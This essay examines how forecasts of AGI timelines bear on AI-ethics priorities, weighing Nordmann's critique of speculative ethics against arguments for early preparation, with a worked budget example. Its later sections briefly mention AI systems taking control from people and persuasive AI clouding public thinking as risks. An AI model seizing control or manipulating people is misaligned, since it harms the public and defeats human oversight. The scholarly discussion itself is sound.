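# How Predictions About AI Shape Ethical Priorities

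## How a forecast enters an ethical argument

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that artificial intelligence raises for the people who build it, use it or live with its effects. Some of these questions concern present harms, those caused by AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance or unsafe advice. Others concern systems that nobody has built and perhaps nobody ever will, including some that might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, funders and governments cannot work on all these questions at once, so they have to rank them, and the ranking depends partly on what they believe AI will be able to do, and when.

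Suppose that two trustees of a foundation must divide a research budget between two projects. One would audit the software that employers and lenders now use to sort applicants. The other would study how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's. The trustees have the same values, and both count a harm equally whether it happens this year or in forty years. But one expects the more capable systems within five years and wants to spend most of the money on the control research, while her colleague expects them in fifty years, if at all, and wants to spend most of it on the audits. They may well accuse each other of callousness, even though their disagreement is about when such systems will arrive.

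People who agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive may still disagree about what to fund. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models and checked by staff, points out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently. A forecast is one premise among several in an ethical argument, and it matters which steps of the argument depend on it.

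### The terms

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given level. People often state a timeline as a single year, but that year is usually the middle of a wide range, so two people who both say "2040" can disagree considerably about how likely AI is to reach that level by 2030.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and forecasts vary with the definition used. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI by its ability to do most economically valuable work. Other definitions collected by Sarma and colleagues require AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or to pursue complex goals without human direction. Transformative AI is AI that changes nearly every part of society quickly and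 deeply. Holden Karnofsky, who defined the term in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, meant a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on society, so the two could arrive decades apart. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so AI's effects may not take as long. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Estimates for AGI itself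 range from the next few years to beyond the middle of the century. An argument about unemployment that relies on one of these dates may well be using the wrong one.

### What makes a question urgent

The judgement that a moral question is urgent depends on how large the harm would be, how probable it is, when it would arrive, how long a protective measure would take, and whether the harm could be undone. A protective measure's lead time is the time from the start of work on it until it takes effect.

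Probability and date of arrival are matters for a forecast. The other considerations depend less on one. The size of a harm is a conditional question. One can ask how bad it would be if AI displaced half of all clerical workers within two years without any view on whether this will happen, although the answer will depend on assumptions about the society in which it happens. Estimating lead time mostly requires knowledge of institutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers can carry from job to job require years of legislative and administrative work. That would be true whatever one thought about AI. Whether anyone can undo a harm is also a conditional question, since one can judge that a bank could reconsider a refused loan, or that nobody could recall a pathogen's design once it had circulated, without predicting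 either event.

The case for working on a present harm requires almost no forecasting, because the harm is certain and already happening. But a researcher who spends two years on a method for auditing hiring software is assuming that employers will still be using that kind of software in two years. This is a modest forecast, but AI systems are changing so fast that it is not always a safe one.

### A worked example

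The numbers in this example are invented. A future harm of 10,000 units (lives, years of life, whatever the trustees agree to count) arrives within ten years with probability *p*. Work now would cut the harm by 2%, that is, by 200 units if the harm comes and by nothing if it does not, so the expected benefit is

0.02 × 10,000 × *p* = 200*p*.

The same work would remove 40 units for certain if the trustees directed it at a present harm. The two options have equal expected value when 200*p* = 40, or *p* = 0.2. A trustee who puts the probability at 10% expects work on the future harm to remove 20 units and so prefers the certain 40, while one who puts it at 50% expects 100 units and prefers to work on the future harm.

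The two trustees rank the options differently because the break-even lies between their probabilities. If the future harm were ten times as large, the break-even would fall to 0.02 and both would put the future first. If work now could cut the original harm by only 0.3%, it would save at most 30 units, so the present 40 would come first even if the harm were certain. People may therefore argue over *p* when it makes no difference to their choice. The 2% is arguably harder to defend than *p*, since it is an estimate of how well a remedy will work on systems that do not yet exist. Expected units are also only one way to compare the options. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, or who will not trade a certain benefit for an uncertain one, would rank them differently on the same forecast.

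So far, the trustees could act only now or never. Suppose instead that the remedy takes three years and that the harm, if it comes, is thirty years off. Even at *p* = 0.9, where the remedy is worth 180 units, the trustees can remove the 40 units of present harm first, start the remedy any time in the next twenty-seven years, and still finish in time. They have to weigh the expected loss from delay, which is 200 units multiplied by the chance that the harm arrives during the time the delay leaves uncovered. Starting a three-year remedy one year later leaves the fourth year from now uncovered. If the chance of the harm in that year is 5%, the expected loss is 10 units. If the harm is almost certainly three decades away, the expected loss is close to zero.

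Lead time also means that a shorter timeline does not always make work on a harm more urgent. A three-year remedy is useless against a harm that arrives in two years, so a trustee who was certain of that date should fund something quicker or turn to the present harm. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, many of the preparations in their report may not be ready in time. They conclude that work should begin immediately, starting with the measures that people can carry out quickly. This is sensible advice for anyone unsure of the date, but someone sure of it would have reason to accept only the preference for quick measures.

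### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Much of the literature divides the issues more crudely, into near-term and long-term, and divides researchers the same way. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels conflate four differences: capabilities (whether an issue arises from current AI systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future), certainty (how well anyone understands the issue), and extremity (whether to prioritize effects on a very large scale). All four are matters of degree.

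Prunkl and Whittlestone make their case by comparing published definitions of near-term and long-term issues. For example, a 2017 guide to AI policy work by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. An issue that arises from today's systems but causes harm over decades does not fit clearly into such definitions, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers have neglected these issues as a result. The table below lists two of their examples, lasting inequality from current algorithms and the slow change of privacy norms, beside the standard long-term worry. The entries are rough, and several are open to dispute.

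| Issue | Capabilities | Timing of impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by hiring or lending software | Current | Immediate, though the inequality may last for generations | High that it occurs, lower on its extent | Serious for individuals, rarely catastrophic |
| Weaker privacy norms because of data-intensive AI | Current | Gradual, over decades | Moderate at best | Very wide reach, with small harms at any one time |
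| Loss of control over superhuman AI | Well beyond current | Unknown date, possibly permanent effects | Low and disputed | Up to human extinction |

A change in the expected timeline most directly affects concerns about loss of control, but it affects others too. Someone who comes to expect transformative AI in ten years has some reason to worry less about privacy norms in forty, because a harm that builds up over four decades presupposes a society that stays roughly as it is. Slow harms from present systems therefore depend on long timelines, even though nobody would call them speculative in the way that superhuman AI is.

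The labels also don't show why people work on what they do. A group may focus on present systems because it puts people alive today first, because it thinks advanced AI is far off or hard to predict, or because it considers today's problems as serious as any future ones. A new forecast should influence the group that thinks advanced AI is distant, but it gives the others little reason to change their programme.

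Prunkl and Whittlestone trace one well-known quarrel to this sort of confusion. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument never assumed they were imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable work on the risk was then. In the terms of the invented example, Etzioni challenged the date, while much of the dispute was about the 2%. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, questioned the 2% directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He doubted that anyone could work on the problem productively yet, and if nobody can, a high *p* does not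 strengthen the case for trying.

The evidence for the four-way distinction is limited to a comparison of definitions from five publications, which does not establish how often the labels mislead anyone. The distinction does not need much more evidence, since it is a proposal for clearer speech. But it omits lead time, so two issues that match on all four dimensions can still differ in how soon someone has to start work on them.

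### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better forecasts can make a technology harder to control, a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) describes the two halves as an early knowledge problem and a late power problem, with an ethical counterpart in which ethics comes either too early to do more than speculate or too late to shape anything. Generative AI is a recent case. Its rollout outpaced policy, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), and many of its risks became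 apparent only after wide deployment.

In the invented example, the trustees could instead hold the money for a few years, after which they would know whether the harm is coming. By then the technology would be harder to change, so the remedy would save 100 units instead of 200. Assuming, generously, that the 40 units of present harm could still be removed, waiting saves 100 units if the harm is coming and 40 if it is not, an average of 40 + 60*p*. Acting at once saves an average of 200*p*. Acting at once is therefore better at *p* = 0.5, by 100 units to 70, while waiting is better at *p* = 0.1, by 46 to 20. The break-even is about 0.29, but it depends on how much harder the technology becomes to change. If delay reduced the remedy's effect by only a tenth, the break-even would rise to about 0.67. A decision to wait for better evidence thus depends on a forecast of how fast the technology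 will become difficult to change.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to do so: keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or predict as early as possible the different futures that a technology might bring. Collingridge's own remedies leaned towards flexibility. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions that they could later correct, and manage entrenchment before it set in. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these proposals. De Jong objects that flexibility also needs foresight, because designers must have some idea of what might go wrong to leave room for correcting it. Some harms also cannot be corrected. If a large quantum computer can break the encryption that protects existing communications,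 an adaptable design will not remove the danger.

Limited foresight seems possible. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than the early literature gave reason to fear. He attributes this to researchers who showed in advance that careless use of machine learning would produce biased decisions, and who proposed ways to prevent it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the same years without the warnings. It does show that algorithmic discrimination, which people now class as a present harm, was partly a prediction not long ago.

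### Four positions

Writers who agree that a technology's effects are hard to predict early and hard to control late still disagree about how far ethics should rely on forecasts. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of the debate over nanotechnology and human enhancement, argues that ethics should leave imagined futures alone, because people start to expect what is merely possible, which uses up moral attention that present technologies need. A contrary view is that forecasts should set priorities, so that a harm comes first if it is grave, reasonably probable and close relative to the time needed to prepare a remedy, even if this takes some effort away from present harms. Others treat predictions as a use of power, since people who can get their picture of the future widely believed also influence what everyone else funds, fears and permits. Some would avoid basing priorities on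 any single timeline and look for measures that work acceptably well whether advanced AI comes early, late or never, a view that Sarma and colleagues largely share.

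## The case against ethics about imagined futures

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, wrote *If and Then* about a debate over technologies that did not exist. In the mid-2000s, ethicists were asking who would have a right to immortality and whether mind-reading machines would invade people's privacy. Nordmann objected to ethical work on removing human limits altogether, which would take breakthroughs that seemed theoretically possible at best. He had no objection to work on enhancements that people could already buy, such as cosmetic surgery. He blamed opponents of the imagined technologies as much as supporters, since condemning an imagined technology also helps to make it credible.

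### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann argues that much of this ethics relies on sentences that begin with a possible invention and end with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the invention were certain. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He accepts, for example, that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he denies that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in murder, because that would follow only if the research were going to succeed within some relevant period, which nobody has shown. In the trustees' calculation, the same mistake would mean working out the expected benefit as if *p* were 1.

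An exponential curve can make speculation about the future look like calculation. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 (about five letters) in 2006, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring it to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Two data points cannot support this forecast. Speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 6,000 bits a minute by the same count. If the interface's speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, but if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would reach only 173. Nordmann's own, more basic objection is that a thought has content, and nobody had established that thoughts exist in the brain in a form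 that an electrode could pick up. Faster spelling was therefore not necessarily progress towards transmitting thoughts.

Describing a radical change as more of what technology has always done can also make it seem inevitable. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called agriculture, plumbing and clothes attempts to transcend human nature, which made objecting to enhancement seem like objecting to those too. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier for people to live in without changing their bodies. He makes the same claim about all known technology, though he admits that it will provoke counterexamples. Past technologies have changed people's values and created new dependencies, but it does not follow that redesigning the body is the next step.

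The most important of these moves for AI is reversing the burden of proof. Nordmann holds that people who want action on a threat must produce evidence for it, as those who warned of global warming had to. He accuses Nick Bostrom of putting that burden on the doubters. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann takes Bostrom to be inferring from uncertainty that the two outcomes are equally probable. He compares this to the creationist's demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

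This seems too harsh. Someone can reject both "never" and "certainly by 2050" without thinking the two equally likely, and Bostrom asked his readers only to consider a possibility, not to act on it. But Nordmann is right that the passage contains no positive evidence for human-level AI by 2050. Something that nobody can prove impossible might have a probability of 60% or one in a million, and anyone dividing a budget needs to know which. Bostrom's supporters could now at least cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines outperforming people was just before 2050.

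### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Thinking through even a careful conditional takes time, and Nordmann considers ethical concern too scarce to devote to incredible futures. He developed the point with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was falling behind the science. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) found that ethicists had since responded with a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, but thought most of it too futuristic. One collection's editors had defended such work, arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the other questions that the same people could have studied.

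Nordmann and Rip give two examples. Ethicists discussed implants that would read thoughts, assuming that linguistics and neurophysiology would advance as quickly as sensors, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter patients' moods and even their personalities. In medicine, ethicists worried about tests that would reveal untreatable diseases, but paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip also suspect that promoters of nanotechnology welcome ethical debate because it makes their promises more credible. They want ethicists to hold people to account for such promises, and to study particular nanotechnologies instead of "nanotechnology" in general, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors, for example, raise different questions.

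The examples show that some topics were neglected, but not that speculation was the cause. King, Whitaker and Jones give another example in *Speculative Ethics*: debate about the moral status of embryos in stem-cell research left little attention for informed consent or the ownership of cell lines. But scientists were already destroying embryos, so in this case one present issue crowded out other present issues. The growth of nanoethics after 2003 also suggests that the total amount of ethical concern is not fixed. A philosopher's working hours and a foundation's annual budget are fixed, so the scarcity argument is stronger for the choices of a single person or foundation than for a whole field.

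King and colleagues treat the scarcity of moral reflection as a matter of justice. They argue that moral reflection should go where it brings the most benefit, and that every moral philosopher ought to be concerned about famine, exploitation and unequal health. This argument may also count against present-focused AI ethics, since a philosopher who studies bias in hiring software is not working on famine either.

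### Judging a world unlike our own

Nordmann has a more radical argument, which would apply even if the future were certain and ethicists had unlimited time. Suppose someone asks whether a society of enhanced people would be a good one. There is little reason to believe in a fixed human nature against which to judge it, and the question is about a world in which present values no longer hold. Applying those values anyway would mean telling future people what is good for them, but without them ethicists would have nothing to say. Nordmann adds that nobody can intelligibly imagine a better humanity as a whole, so people discuss single traits, such as memory or lifespan, as if a person were a product with a specification.

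This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a civilisation of digital minds would be better than ours, but much less of a problem for judging catastrophes. We can judge that it would be bad for a machine or a flood to kill people in 2100 without sharing their outlook. If the argument ruled out that judgement, it would also rule out most of the case for climate policy, yet Nordmann himself doubts that governments are doing enough about the climate.

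Nordmann wants ethicists to ask why people should now accept a particular promise of a technological future, instead of asking what the future will bring. They can answer this question from what is known today, by examining how credible the promise is, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the promise implies is wrong with life as it is. If a company promises AGI, for instance, they would ask what evidence it has and what it wants from the public in the meantime. Nordmann still allows thought experiments, provided that nobody mistakes them for foresight. Descartes, for example, could learn something from imagining a demon that deceived him without believing that it existed.

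Nordmann also recommends patience. Ethicists who waited for a real problem with nanotechnology eventually got one, when scientists began to ask whether nanoparticles were toxic. But waiting is subject to Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time a technology's problems are clear, the technology is often hard to change.

### Putting documented harms first

Critics of the debate about advanced AI have mostly kept the argument from scarcity and dropped the one about standpoint. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in 2024, arguing that the pursuit of AGI grew out of utopian and eugenic ideas and that developers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that most AI ethicists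 regard concern about AGI as a dangerous diversion from more pressing risks to existing social groups. Establishing that most hold this view would take a survey, but the view is certainly common.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, object to the attention ethicists give to the moral status of machines, meaning whether a machine could have interests that count for their own sake. They complain that ethicists treat the possible suffering of future machines as urgent while biased systems are already harming people. Their examples include COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool in American criminal justice that disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high risk, and a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down women's applications. They hold that philosophy about machine minds should not be forbidden but must come second to protecting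 human rights.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides also counted publications and found 9,694 on robot rights and moral status and 8,769 on reducing bias, so scholars write about the two subjects in similar amounts. But the work on bias had about 43 grants per hundred publications, compared with 14 for the work on moral status, and about ten policy documents per hundred publications, compared with fewer than two. They call this mismatch between scholarship and institutions a blind spot, but it favours work on bias, the subject they think deserves priority. The figures are also hard to reconcile with their statement that research on harms to people is comparatively underfunded.

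They accept that the figures do not show speculative work displacing work on bias, a question that experiments on distraction address more directly. The count suggests that scholars divide their effort about evenly, which is partly what the scarcity argument concerns. But an even split could give machine minds too much or too little attention, depending on how likely such minds are and what early work on them could achieve. The count does not cover existential risk, which has a separate literature.

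El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues against the literature on existential risk. He classes labour displacement, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself) as speculative ones. In his view, attention to speculative risks wastes policy effort on systems that nobody yet knows how to govern, and it lets dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. He argues that it also leads the public to accept present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who told an audience in Lisbon in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today, through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation".

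The two levels are less distinct than El Louadi suggests. His figure for labour displacement, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast rather than a count of jobs lost. He places superintelligence "5-10+ years" away, and anyone who took five years seriously would want to start immediately on any remedy with a long lead time. He would presumably answer that the work is futile, since he rates the problem's tractability as near zero. That is a dispute about the trustees' 2%, and calling the risk speculative does not make it easier to settle.

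Someone could reach much the same priorities just by doubting the forecasts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about existential risk from AI bear on the relative priority of immediate harms from AI, and may also make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. A person with these doubts should change their priorities if the evidence for the risk gets stronger. Karthikeyan and Boudourides have less reason to do so, because they think people already wronged by existing systems have a prior claim.

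### In defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative possibilities would be very harmful and others very good. People ought to find out which are which, which takes ethical analysis, so they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. Ethicists should therefore not choose what to study by likelihood alone. If they waited until a problem was imminent, scientists would have to choose between lines of research without moral guidance and might spend years on a solution that turned out to be unacceptable.

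King and colleagues object that an ethicist would have to examine every possible future to find the few that matter. They think it makes more sense to study the issues that are most morally significant and most likely to arise. But nobody surveys every present injustice before choosing one to work on, and an ethicist can usually discard a scenario with only a rough idea of how bad and how plausible it is. Their own rule counts moral significance as well as likelihood, so they are closer to Roache than they seem to think.

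Roache's examples are weaker than her argument. She mentions a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, in case it created a black hole that destroyed the Earth. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously. The same reasoning would forbid all chemical synthesis, since some new compound might conceivably destroy the ozone layer. (It is hard to say how improbable a catastrophe can be and still create duties.) Roache also imagines a child trapped in a cave, for whom a rescue team would search even if it would probably not find the child alive. But the rescuers know there is a child in the cave and doubt only whether they will succeed, whereas with a speculative technology, nobody knows whether there is anyone to rescue.

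Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, accepts much of the criticism but thinks speculation can serve a different purpose. He argues that ethics depends on assumptions about the future and must examine how well founded they are. When too little is known for applied ethics to advise on actual decisions, he thinks philosophers should treat their work as exploration, clarifying concepts and examining the hopes and fears that people attach to a technology. According to de Jong, Grunwald thinks this matters because the way people first talk about a technology influences later debate.

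This would help prevent foreshortening, since readers who know that a scenario is exploratory are less likely to take it for a prediction. It is also close to Nordmann's own proposal, which draws on Grunwald's earlier work on assessing visions of technology. But it would leave no more time for present problems, because a philosopher exploring machine consciousness is still not studying hiring software, whatever the work is called.

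Drawing on the development of environmental ethics, Diane Michelfelder argues in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) that speculative thinking can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue and, most importantly, raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. A scenario can do all this without coming true. Nordmann tolerates thought experiments, so he could accept most of this argument, and it doesn't establish how much speculation is worthwhile. The environmental example is still awkward for him, because there was good evidence of global warming by 2007 partly because scientists had taken the possibility seriously when the evidence was much weaker.

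De Jong proposes matching the kind of ethics to the maturity of the technology, using a scale adapted from the one engineers use to rate technical readiness. While a technology is little more than a vision, ethicists should ask who is promoting the vision, what it assumes and who would have to live with the results. As the technology matures and its effects become clearer, they should turn to outcomes. On this view, Nordmann's question is the right one to start with but becomes less useful as the technology matures. AI is hard to place on such a scale because some of its risks come from products already on sale and others from systems that may never exist.

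### Which AI risks now resemble climate change?

Nordmann exempts global warming from his criticism, although it too concerns the future. People had taken care to establish that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible. The prediction assumed no new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science, and in a physical model it followed from conditions that people had already created. People then began to look for ways to slow or stop the warming. Nobody, he remarks, was asking for an ethics of life in a world under water. His exemption therefore allows ethicists to ask whether the trend will continue and what would stop it, but not to draft moral rules for life after the flooding.

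The passage he quotes from Bostrom would have failed this test in 2007, because it did not point to any trend. Some AI risks now pass easily, such as discrimination by automated systems and the concentration of computing power in a few firms, because they could become much worse without any new discovery.

El Louadi, perhaps unintentionally, supplies some evidence that more ambitious risks might also pass. He cites scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held smoothly across more than six orders of magnitude. He uses them to argue against an intelligence explosion, since the curve shows no sudden acceleration and people supply all the inputs. But Nordmann found the same kind of steady trend, requiring no breakthrough, in the climate case. A risk is therefore more like global warming than immortality if it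 requires only more capable versions of present systems and developers keep paying for them.

The resemblance is incomplete, however. Prediction error does not measure how much harm a system could do, just as bits per minute did not measure progress towards transmitting thoughts. Climate scientists have a physical model that connects emissions to temperature, but nobody has a comparable model that connects a system's prediction error to people's ability to control it. A trend in something more directly related to the danger, such as how long a system can pursue a goal without help, would be better evidence.

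El Louadi also argues that progress is becoming harder. He reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score more than 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, which makes them a poor guide to whether ability is levelling off.

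Other researchers think that AGI does require a breakthrough. *Measuring the Machine* cites Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who say that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. If they are right, scaling up such systems will not lead to AGI. But developers have also built systems that combine text with other kinds of data, and the claim does not apply to those.

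Recursive self-improvement would fail the test on El Louadi's evidence, since he found no instance of it. But his evidence ends in November 2025 and may no longer hold. A measured rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves would be the kind of trend Nordmann requires. Machine consciousness is harder to test this way. *Measuring the Machine* notes that there are limits to what anyone can say even about human consciousness, so it is unclear what one would measure.

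Nordmann also counts a scenario as a reasonable extrapolation if it is used to justify research that someone is already funding. AGI qualifies, since OpenAI's charter defines the company's mission in terms of it. Even someone who thinks AGI is impossible therefore has reason to ask why the public should accept the promise of it. This test does not show how likely AGI is, but Nordmann thinks ethicists can do without that knowledge, and claims that they need not tell better scenarios from worse ones. Yet to apply his climate test, somebody has to judge whether a trend is real, whether it will continue and whether it leads to the harm in question. Those judgements are forecasts, and he needs them to explain why a warming climate deserves attention and immortality does not.

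## The case for letting forecasts set priorities

If ethicists need forecasts even to explain why global warming matters more than immortality, they could reasonably rely on them for more than that. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe that a credible forecast can oblige someone to start work now. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may well arrive within a few decades, and perhaps within a few years.
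2. Some of the harms it could cause would be vast or irreversible.
3. Some remedies would take longer to prepare than the time between clear evidence of the danger and the harm itself.
4. People who can prepare a remedy for a grave and reasonably likely harm ought to have it ready in time.
5. They therefore ought to start before the evidence is complete.

The conclusion does not follow without the third premise. Acting on incomplete evidence is necessary only when a remedy takes longer to prepare than the warning time allows. Suppose a remedy takes six years and convincing evidence would appear two years before the harm. Waiting for the evidence would leave people unprotected for four years, and if the harm is irreversible, the remedy may come too late to be useful. If the evidence would appear ten years ahead, nobody has to start early, however terrible the harm. The argument also assumes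 that early work would achieve something, as with the trustees' 2%.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the prospect of superhuman AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades. In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists remarked that we would hardly tell the aliens to call us when they got here. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), the message is an email, and humanity answers with an automatic out-of-office reply.

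The comparison shows that an event being decades away is no excuse for doing nothing. Russell makes a similar point about an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in about fifty years. Nobody would wait until the year before impact to start work, because nobody could know how long it would take to find a way of stopping it. But a message from the aliens, or a measured orbit, more or less settles the first premise, which is the disputed one in the case of AI. The aliens would also come whether or not anyone on Earth wanted them, whereas people are building AI and could presumably stop.

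Russell also answers Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He thinks a more accurate analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies are already spending heavily to build AGI, so in his view working out how to control it is part of the project.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses what people should prepare for in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably lead to a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort, once it equalled human effort,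 would grow at least 25-fold a year, because developers get about ten times as much work from the same computing power each year and increase their computing power about 2.5-fold. In an online post about the paper, they say they would expect very rapid progress even if computing power stopped growing and AI did not improve itself.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed of technological change by compressing the last hundred years into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Because people would not speed up along with the technology, the effect would be similar to technology developing at its actual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less warning of new problems, but many preparations would still take about as long as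 they do now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" that such a period would bring. AI systems might take control from people, a risk the two discuss only briefly because others have written so much about it. Another challenge is new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. A dictator with an automated army would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers, and a regime could use AI to make its values permanent. Countries and companies might race to claim resources in space, and competition might reward whoever took the most risks. Persuasive AI could make it harder for the public to think clearly. The list also includes the rights of digital minds, the risk of missing out on great benefits, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

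MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people could leave some of these problems to AI if it becomes so capable. But a pathogen or a coup could come before any AI that people had reason to trust. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, also have to be in place beforehand. Governments might sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will be ahead, but a government that has already won has little to gain from it. Slow institutions also need reform before an emergency requires them to act quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, testing AI tools that help officials make decisions, and drafting laws on property in space.

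The list does not help much in deciding what to do first. Several of its items depend on a chain of forecasts. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an intelligence explosion within fifteen years and, if it happens, a 25% chance of a race for space resources soon afterwards. Early work on space law then has a 10% chance of being needed in that period, and the great powers might ignore the law anyway. A coup by someone who controls automated forces depends on fewer forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse keep saying "if", so they do not foreshorten the conditional in Nordmann's sense, but a reader who has gone through nine or ten challenges in a row can easily forget the "if".

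### The forecast of September 2026

Nordmann's climate test requires a real trend, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) claim to have found one in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern machine learning, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also cite measurements showing that the length of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a human expert would need, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, AI systems will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

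CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its report on a 2025 workshop that some observers consider AI's role in research a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop took place before Anthropic's reported rise, but that rise comes from the company's measurement of itself.

Chan and colleagues are more confident about automation than about its consequences. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, but they say only that preliminary evidence suggests this could cause an intelligence explosion. They do not give a probability for either.

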